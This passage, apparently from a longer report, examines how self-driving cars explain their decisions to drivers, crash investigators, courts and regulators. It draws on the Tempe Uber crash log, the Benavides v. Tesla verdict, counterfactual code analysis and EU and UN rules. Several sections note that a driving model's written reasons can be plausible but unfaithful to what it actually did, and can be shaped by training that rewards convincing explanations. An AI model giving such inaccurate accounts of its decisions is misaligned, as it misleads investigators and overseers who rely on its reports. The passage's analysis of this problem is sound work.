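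Only 12 people used each display, and six failures in one session would make anyone wary. Wang and colleagues left out the car's numerical confidence in each detection to avoid overloading drivers, so we can't tell from the study whether showing uncertainty would have helped.

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, 30 people chose the route while a simulated car handled the driving. At each junction, an assistant recommended a direction, which was wrong about 30% of the time. It explained its advice with a sentence, a heat map or a decision tree. People preferred the sentences and made fewer mistakes with them.

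But the explanations people liked did not always help them. In a second experiment, a system that balanced each person's preferences against their performance led to fewer mistakes than one that followed preferences alone.

The advantage of sentences may not carry over to real driving models. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand. They trained participants to recognise certain clues, such as a reference to the weather, and planted those clues in the wrong explanations. The experiment therefore measured how easily people spot a known clue in each format, whereas a driving model that writes fluent reasons for a bad lane change provides no such clue.

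### Explanations from real driving models

Few experiments have used explanations from a working driving model. The online studies of the Concept-Wrapper Network did, but they did not test takeovers. *UniDrive* (2026) also used such explanations, asking 25 licensed drivers to compare those from different vision-language models and choose the better one. The drivers clearly preferred UniDrive's more detailed text, and the paper concludes that people find it more reliable and useful.

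This choice measures plausibility, since the participants did not have to predict a car's behaviour or catch its errors. More detailed explanations may also not be more useful to drivers, given Wang's evidence that the information drivers prefer might slow them down. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones.

None of these experiments compared a faithful explanation with a merely plausible one for the same decision. The rule-based veto of Jain and colleagues would suit this comparison because it records which stated fact ruled out a path. One group of drivers would see that fact, and another would see a fluent caption written from the video. Both groups would supervise the same car, and researchers would count missed errors and needless takeovers.

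The experiment would have to be fairly large. If drivers catch 80% of the car's errors with the captions and 90% with the faithful explanations, researchers would need about 200 errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if some drivers are consistently better than others. In the study of silent failures, 12 drivers used each display and encountered 72 errors between them.

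## Reconstructing and judging a decision after a crash

A crash investigator has months to use an explanation, whereas a driver may have only seconds, but the investigator depends on what the car recorded and what its manufacturer hands over. The investigator must establish what the car sensed, what it decided and what it would have done in different circumstances. A court may then have to decide who is responsible.

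Many cars have an event data recorder, which stores the speed, steering and pedal use in the seconds around a crash. Suppose the self-driving car in the truck scene pulls out and the faster car hits it. The event recorder would show a lane change at 30 metres per second whether perception had missed the faster car or the planner had misjudged its speed. To tell these apart, an investigator needs a decision log, which also contains the detected objects, their predicted paths, the trajectories the planner considered and any intervention by separate safety software.

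### Tempe, 2018: a log and the rules behind it

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. Uber gave the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a detailed dataset and a playback of the sensor data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified Herzberg and where it expected her to go:

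| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
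| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The log shows that the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, but only the software's rules explain why this mattered. The software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but whenever the classification changed, it ignored those positions and started again. If it had continuously classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it could have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

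Another rule delayed the braking. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. Uber added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and the car didn't alert the driver when the delay began. If braking within those limits still could not prevent a collision after the delay, the car sounded an alert and slowed only gradually, as it did 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

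With these figures, an investigator can work out when the car could still have stopped. When the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 20 metres per second and was nearly 50 metres away. Within Uber's limits, it would have needed about 42 metres to stop, including 26 while the braking built up. It could therefore have stopped in time if it had predicted her path correctly and braked at once. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was only about 22 metres away and could no longer have stopped within those limits.

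Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This what-if answer is useful, but it came from the company under investigation. An independent check would require running the old and new software on the same recorded data.

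The log and the software's readable rules provided the decisive evidence about the software. Explanations generated by the car played no part. A caption generator working from the video might have written "pedestrian crossing" and hidden the fault. A faithful explanation 2.5 seconds before impact would have been "bicycle travelling in the left lane, keeping speed". This would have described the road incorrectly but led investigators to the problem.

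The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's distraction by her phone. The main evidence for this was video from a camera facing into the car. The agency also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. But it does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages, so plaintiffs must prove what happened with other evidence.

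### Benavides v. Tesla: a dispute over the log

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot switched on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the compensatory damages at $42.6 million and the punitive damages at $200 million.

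The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. A forensic expert working for them recovered the material. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. A decision log is of little use to injured people if the manufacturer controls it and they cannot find out what it contains.

The disputed evidence about the car was a log, but the log may not have decided the case. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that trust in Tesla came up several times, and that the plaintiffs' lawyer called the name "Autopilot" misleading. Tesla later argued that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about the system, according to Electrek (2026). The jury was therefore judging how Tesla had presented Autopilot as well as how the software worked. Neither a readable rule nor an explanation generated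 by the car appears to have mattered.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, a business coalition asked that court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the ruling would expand product liability by creating a duty to adopt non-standard safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

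In another fatal crash, a Tesla drove into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The main question was whether the driver or the software was controlling the speed. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A record of pedal use can be more useful here than any account of the planner's reasons.

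### Questioning the decision code

A log shows what the car did, but an investigator may also want to know what it would have done in a slightly different situation. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool for answering such questions by applying automated reasoning to the car's decision code.

Judson and colleagues simulated a crash in which a self-driving car enters an intersection without the right of way and collides with a car that is signalling a right turn but goes straight on. They trained three versions of the self-driving car that all behave this way. The "standard" car's reward penalises crashes heavily, the "impatient" car's depends only on speed, and the "pathological" car gets most of its reward from causing crashes.

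An investigator might ask whether the car would still have moved if the other car had signalled differently:

1. The investigator takes the recorded values from the moment of the decision, such as the other car's position (1.376) and its signal (right).
2. The investigator lets the signal take any of its three possible values, keeps everything else fixed, and excludes what actually happened.
3. The software runs the code with the signal as an unknown, a technique called symbolic execution. Wherever the code can branch, the software follows each branch that the unknown value allows and records the conditions that lead there. In this case there are three paths.
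4. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for a case in which the car does not move.

The solver checks whether this statement is always true:

(φ ∧ ¬*F* ∧ Π) → β

Here φ describes the permitted scenarios, ¬*F* excludes the actual one, Π is the logic of the code, and β is "the car moves". The solver finds a different signal that would have kept the standard car where it was, and proves that no such signal exists for the other two cars. Each answer takes about eight seconds.

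The investigator still cannot tell the impatient car from the pathological one, so they ask another question in which the other car's position can also vary between 1.0 and 1.5.

| Car | Always moves, whatever the signal? | Always moves, whatever the signal and position? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No |
| Impatient | Yes | Yes |
| Pathological | Yes | No |

The answers to the two questions together distinguish all three cars. The standard car took the signal into account and was misled by it. The impatient car moved regardless of the signal or the other car's position. The pathological car also moved regardless of the signal, but it waited when the other car was in certain positions, which is consistent with trying to cause a crash.

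Written explanations could not have distinguished the standard car from the pathological one because, as Judson and colleagues point out, the explanation for both would be that moving was unlikely to cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal.

The tool analyses the whole program rather than the learned model alone. In another example, a correct decision tree misjudged a patient's health risk because the surrounding code supplied pounds and inches where the tree expected kilograms and metres. In four seconds, the tool found a weight at which the program would have given a different answer. A driving policy could have the same problem if it received the gap to a truck in feet but treated the number as metres.

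These proofs cover only what the car would have decided, not how the other driver would have reacted, so they cannot show by themselves that a different decision would have prevented the crash. They also assume that the log is accurate, that the code is the version the car was running, and that the code always gives the same output for the same input.

### Why small policies are easier to question

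This method does not require a policy that a person can read, since the three cars had learned policies. But the features that make a policy readable also make it easier to analyse. A tree with 16 leaves has at most 16 paths for the solver to consider, and its named inputs let an investigator ask about "left lane occupied" directly.

Large neural networks lack both advantages. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so each unit acts as a branch. Even 300 such units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible combinations of branches. Many of these can never occur, and specialised solvers do not have to check the rest one by one, but the work can still grow very quickly. In the tests of Judson and colleagues, letting a single position vary made the analysis 20 to 30 times slower. They suggest adding solvers designed for neural networks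 in future work.

A network that takes in camera images has no separate input for a turn signal. To find out what it would have done with a different signal, an investigator has to edit the signal in the images and run the network again. This requires the original sensor data, the exact network and the software around it, and any random numbers it used, since a model like Alpamayo can produce different trajectories from the same scene. Testing a thousand edited scenes may give a good picture of the network's behaviour, but it cannot rule out exceptions in untested scenes.

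### Negligence and product defects

A car cannot pay damages, so the law has to hold a person or company liable. Judson and colleagues suggest starting with whoever controls the software and profits from it, much as an employer is often liable for what its employees do.

In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In the Tempe case, such a claim could concern the distracted safety driver or Uber's supervision of its drivers. A product liability claim depends mainly on whether the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. European Union rules make manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). A claim under such rules could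 focus on the software's failure to keep Herzberg's earlier positions, even if its engineers had been careful.

In a negligence case, a readable policy can help the person suing its maker. Suppose the car in the truck scene has a readable policy that never checks the left lane. After a crash, the injured driver's lawyer could point to the missing rule and argue that any competent engineer would have noticed it. If a neural planner had the same fault, the manufacturer could reply that nobody could have found it by inspection. This gives manufacturers an incentive to keep policies opaque. Liability without fault weakens that incentive, because the manufacturer is responsible for the defect even if its engineers could not reasonably have noticed it.

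Some difference remains. Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A company might argue this about a fault deep inside a network. The argument would be weak if a known method, such as removing an object from the scene and rerunning the planner, would have exposed the fault. Finland does not allow this defence, while Germany generally does, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

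Whether the fault lay in perception or planning also matters less to an injured person than to an engineer. If perception missed the faster car, the planner may have made a sensible decision with the information it had, but the automated vehicle as a whole can still be defective.

### Disclosure and presumptions under the new EU rules

Directive 2024/2853 updates the EU's product liability rules and explicitly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Two of its provisions are directly relevant to black-box planners.

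Under Article 9, once an injured person has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way. Reed Smith notes that this may mean compiling or classifying information rather than handing over existing documents. A manufacturer might have to turn a raw log into a timeline like the one from Tempe. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume the product was defective.

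Article 10 also helps a claimant for whom disclosure is not enough. The court must presume a defect, a causal link between the defect and the harm, or both if two conditions are met:

- Technical or scientific complexity, for example, makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the point.
- The claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

In the truck scene, the injured driver might show that the self-driving car pulled out in front of a clearly visible vehicle, which suggests a defect. If the decision came from a neural planner that even experts could not explain, the court could presume the defect. The manufacturer could still rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the other driver had suddenly accelerated, but it would need good evidence about the car's behaviour. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep detailed logs and use planners they can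 test.

At first, the benefit of these rules will depend on where a crash happens. All 27 member states must apply them from 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished changing their laws (Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia) and twelve with draft legislation. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. A directive generally does not bind private companies until a country has put it into national law, so people injured in a country that is late may not be able to rely on the new presumptions against a manufacturer.

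Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding versions of the "excessive difficulties" condition, and courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows them.

These provisions do not cover ordinary negligence claims. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made evidence easier to obtain in such cases, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the resulting gaps. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back.

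### The car's own account as evidence

A manufacturer might offer a driving model's stated reasoning as an understandable account of its decision. Suppose the log from the truck scene contains the sentence "left lane clear, changing lane". This proves that the model produced those words before the crash, but not that they influenced the lane change. In tests on Alpamayo-1.5, deleting the reasoning text usually made little difference to the path.

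The sentence can still help an investigator decide where to look. It suggests that the model failed to recognise the faster car, and the detection log or sensor data may confirm this. Without that confirmation, the sentence should not count as proof of what the model perceived, because driving models sometimes misdescribe the scene.

An answer that a language model gives a lawyer after the crash played no part in the manoeuvre, and it can easily be a false account of the model's decision. Judson and colleagues' statement that "while the human can lie, the car cannot" applies only to answers that a solver derives from the code.

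Courts should be particularly cautious when a company uses such text in its own defence. A sentence that sounds careful may partly reflect training that rewarded convincing explanations. Average results from faithfulness tests are also not enough, because the text may affect the path in some scenes and not in others. An independent expert could test the sentence on the crash itself:

1. Run the same model on the recorded sensor data, with the original text and random numbers, and confirm that it produces the same trajectory.
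2. Delete, reverse and paraphrase the sentence, and generate a new trajectory each time.
3. Leave the text alone and remove the faster car from the images.
4. Repeat the tests with other random numbers to see how much the trajectory varies by chance.

If the expert reverses the sentence to "left lane occupied, staying behind the truck" and the car still changes lanes, the court should give the original sentence almost no weight as the reason for the manoeuvre. If the car stays in its lane, the sentence did influence the decision, and because "left lane clear" was false, the sentence was also part of the defect.

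## Showing a regulator how the car decides

A regulator has to decide in advance whether to allow thousands of cars onto the road, whereas a court examines one manoeuvre after a crash. The regulator could require a policy that people can read, an explanation of how the car decides, a record of its decisions, or only safe behaviour in tests. As of December 2026, the major regimes rely mainly on tests, written safety arguments and reports of what goes wrong, and none requires a readable policy.

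### Europe's answer to opacity

In the EU, a manufacturer needs official permission, called type approval, before it can sell a model of vehicle. This works well for brakes because a laboratory can reproduce most of the conditions that matter. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) extended type approval to vehicles that drive themselves without a supervising driver. The regulation covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking.

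In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) examines how this regulation deals with systems that nobody can fully inspect. He starts from three forms of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell described: companies keep their algorithms secret, most people cannot read code, and machine learning does not work the way people reason. He adds a fourth, the opacity of behaviour that emerges on open roads. In the truck scene, for example, even an engineer who understood the planner completely could not be sure how the driver of the faster car would react.

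Eriksson argues that the regulation responds by limiting where the car may drive, testing the behaviour of the whole system in chosen scenarios instead of the mechanisms of its components, and moving much of the checking to after release. In his view, type approval therefore never resolves the uncertainty, and the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

### Limits, tests and monitoring

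Much of the regulation's text supports him. The manufacturer defines the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive, such as certain roads in daylight without snow. The car has to recognise when it reaches the edge of this domain and bring itself to a safe stop. The scheme also allows no more than 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment that starts to lift the cap, first for valet parking. Such limits reduce the number of situations the car can meet, but they don't make its decisions any easier to understand.

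The scenario tests also assess behaviour, so a decision tree and a neural network pass them in the same way, by responding correctly. One of the lane-change tests is essentially the truck scene, with a vehicle approaching from behind that makes the manoeuvre impossible. Other tests cover a stop signal from a police officer and a pedestrian who crosses near an object such as a ball. A decision tree that lacks the right inputs can fail both.

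For a vehicle that cuts in, the regulation states exactly when the automated car must avoid a collision. It must do so if the time to collision at that moment is greater than

*v* / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here *v* is the difference in speed, β is the car's maximum braking (6 metres per second squared for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds the car needs to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the braking takes to build up. If the truck pulled into the car's lane while travelling 5 metres per second slower than the car, the threshold would be 0.67 seconds. The car would have to avoid a crash if the gap were more than about 3.3 metres, provided the truck had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Anyone can read this rule, but it specifies only the outcome, so the manufacturer can use any policy that achieves it.

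After release, the manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay of crashes that cause injuries or serious damage. It has a month to report certain other problems, such as driving outside the permitted conditions. It must also submit a yearly report showing that the cars perform as safely as the pre-release assessment suggested.

Much of the checking has to wait until then because the target death rate is too low to verify quickly. The regulation's indicative target is one death per 10 million hours of operation. To be 95% confident of meeting it, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving eight hours a day, would take almost seven years to drive that many hours, and a major software update could restart the count.

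### What the authority can see inside

Eriksson's description fits the scenario tests better than it fits the regulation as a whole. The manufacturer must also give the authority an account of how the system works, which includes:

- a list of all inputs, with their working ranges and a description of how each one affects the car's behaviour
- a diagram of the system's units and the signals between them, including a "characterisation of decision-making"
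- the outline of the software architecture, and evidence of how the engineers arrived at the system's logic

A separate hazard analysis has to cover the decision-making process. The authority then spot-checks whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the manufacturer has put it into practice. It also tests how the car reacts to faults in individual units.

The EU therefore requires an explanation of how the car decides, but the explanation can be shallow. For a decision tree with 19 named inputs, the manufacturer can easily describe the effect of each. For an end-to-end network, the manufacturer might list "front camera" as a single input and write that the system uses it to detect and respond to road users, which would be true but explain almost nothing. The regulation does not specify how detailed the description must be or require the manufacturer to test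 it, for example by removing an object from the scene and rerunning the planner.

Motional's experimental robotaxi shows how much the level of detail matters. Its planner had no input for cyclists, but the car would probably have passed a simple cyclist test because separate safety software stopped it each time. A list of the whole system's inputs would not have exposed the fault either, because it would have included sensors that could detect cyclists. A diagram of the signals between perception and planner might have exposed it if the diagram had named the types of object the planner received, and so might a fault test that disabled the safety software. An end-to-end network may have no such signals to draw, so the same disclosure duty can reveal less about the systems that are hardest to understand.

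The hazard analysis can also remain secret from the public, because the manufacturer keeps it and only has to let the authority inspect it.

### What the car must record

The regulation requires a much narrower record than the decision log a crash investigator would want. The car must record events such as emergency manoeuvres, collisions and aborted lane changes, with the time, position, software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. It stores an ordinary lane change only if an emergency, a collision or a similar event follows within 30 seconds.

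If the car in the truck scene pulled out and the faster car hit it, the record would have to show little more than a lane change followed by a collision. The regulation doesn't define a "reason", so "slower vehicle ahead" might count as one, even if it didn't reflect how the planner made the decision.

The timestamps need only be accurate to within one second, and a car at motorway speed travels 30 metres in that time. Investigators could not have reconstructed the Tempe crash from such a record, because the software's predictions changed within tenths of a second.

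The EU's AI Act does little to fill these gaps. It requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not apply this duty directly to vehicles that need type approval, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The stated reasons (recitals) for the March 2026 amendment do not mention the AI Act.

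### The UN's safety case

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. It adopted identical requirements under two treaties, and its officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The two versions are UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States and China.

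The central requirement is a safety case, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. One claim might be that the car never changes lane into the path of a faster vehicle. The manufacturer could argue that the car's perception system detects such vehicles from far enough away and that a written rule rejects any trajectory that would come too close to one. The evidence might be detection rates from road tests, a proof that the rule works if its inputs are correct, and simulations of the complete car.

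The draft does not prescribe a single performance threshold (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In March, a co-chair of the group that wrote it said that the draft relies more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers must also submit to audits of their safety management, show that their simulators and other test methods are credible, and equip cars to record safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026).

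A safety case does not have to include a readable policy, but it gives the manufacturer a reason to use one, because a proof about a small decision tree or a written veto covers every case within its assumptions, while tests of a black box cover only the cases tested. A safety case can also contain weak evidence, such as thousands of model-generated sentences giving sensible reasons for the car's manoeuvres. An assessor should give these sentences little weight without counterfactual tests.

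Much will depend on how strictly authorities judge these arguments. Guidance that went to the UN forum in November 2026 covers the structure of safety cases and the evidence they need, according to UNECE (2026). The rules may also change soon, since UNECE's *ADS IWG* lists data storage and safety cases among the existing requirements that need amendment or improvement.

### Britain, the United States and China

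Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to be able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government's safety principles must aim for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, and creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. It leaves the detailed technical requirements to later regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

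The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. Companies must also report certain crashes involving automated driving. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew this reporting programme for three years, with fewer requirements and more focus on safety-critical information. Crash reports can reveal a pattern of failures, but companies file them only after a crash and do not have to explain how the planner works.

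The UN rules could change this, though not automatically. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 treaty is expected to begin adding all or part of a new global regulation to its own rules, but can give notice that it is unable to. In October, NHTSA (2026) submitted a paper to the UN working group that lists possible chapters on safety cases, safety management and data reporting. The paper suggests that American officials are considering similar tools, but it creates no duties for manufacturers.

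According to UNECE, China's representative told a UN meeting in January that its corresponding national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. China has a separate mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, for data recording in automated cars.

| Rules | What the company must show | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Regulation 2022/1426 | Safe behaviour in scenarios, how inputs affect behaviour, a safety argument, event records | National approval authority | Before sale, after serious incidents and every year |
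| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | A safety case, audited safety management, credible tests, data storage | Approval authority, or whoever national law names | Before sale and during use |
| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safe and legal driving without human monitoring | Transport secretary | Before authorisation and during use |
| United States, federal rules | Self-certified compliance with general standards, reports of certain crashes | NHTSA | Mostly after crashes |
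| China, national regulation | Requirements based on the UN draft, with more detail | National authorities | Before sale and during use, if it follows the UN draft |

### Should regulators require interpretability?

People who oppose requiring readable policies argue that road users need safe cars, and that it matters little whether anyone can read the policy. They say such a requirement might keep a safer black box off the road. The UN rules avoid this danger because they are "technology neutral", as Siddartha Khastgir puts it in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

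It is uncertain how much a readable policy would reduce safety. Small decision trees did badly in simulated robot control, but some readable policies matched or nearly matched learned ones in simulated driving. None of these comparisons measured crashes on real roads.

A duty to explain decisions in words could also make the explanations less accurate. A regulator that graded explanations by how sensible they sounded would encourage manufacturers to reward only the reasoning during training. When NVIDIA's model was trained this way, its text matched its trajectory less often.

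The opposing argument is that tests cannot cover rare situations, so regulators need to know how the car decides in order to judge what it will do in them. The EU regulation already reflects this limit of testing. It requires the manufacturer to demonstrate, to the authority's satisfaction, that the car remains under safe control in conditions nobody has tested. The manufacturer can do this only by reasoning from what is known about the system. Good behaviour in tests is a weak basis for that reasoning if the car behaved well for the wrong reason, as the robotaxi did around cyclists.

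In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, Avenoso (2026) makes a related complaint about cars that still need a supervising driver. He heads the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, and argues that Europe's systems for transparency and investigation have not kept up with vehicle software.

Yet rare situations would still be hard to judge with a readable policy. A regulator could see that a decision tree had no rule for a mattress coming loose from a truck, but could not tell from the tree whether the perception system would recognise the mattress. Cynthia Rudin's proposal to consider banning black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well is also hard to apply to driving. It would still allow a black box that was safer, but someone would first have to establish whether the two systems were equally safe. If checking one system against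 a fixed target takes 30 million hours, comparing two systems with nearly the same safety would take far more.

The EU has a stronger case for requiring evidence about how the car decides than for restricting its design. It already requires manufacturers to describe how each input affects the car's behaviour, and it could also require them to test that description. For the truck scene, a manufacturer would remove the faster car from the planner's input, vary that car's speed and distance in other tests, and report when the decision changed. This would be easy with a decision tree and laborious with a neural network, but the rule would allow both. The EU could also require the car to record the planner's inputs and the trajectories it rejected, at least for the seconds before a crash. Neither requirement would depend on whether the car can describe its reasons in words.

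Authorities would need people able to judge such evidence. According to the proposal for a UN working group on AI in vehicles, UNECE's *AI*, approval authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop these systems. By spring 2026 the group had produced a first consolidated draft on the uses and risks of AI in vehicles and emerging ways to manage them, as UNECE's *AI informal group status report to GRVA* (2026) describes. Any changes to the UN driving rules will take longer. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a request for a second phase of work, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029.
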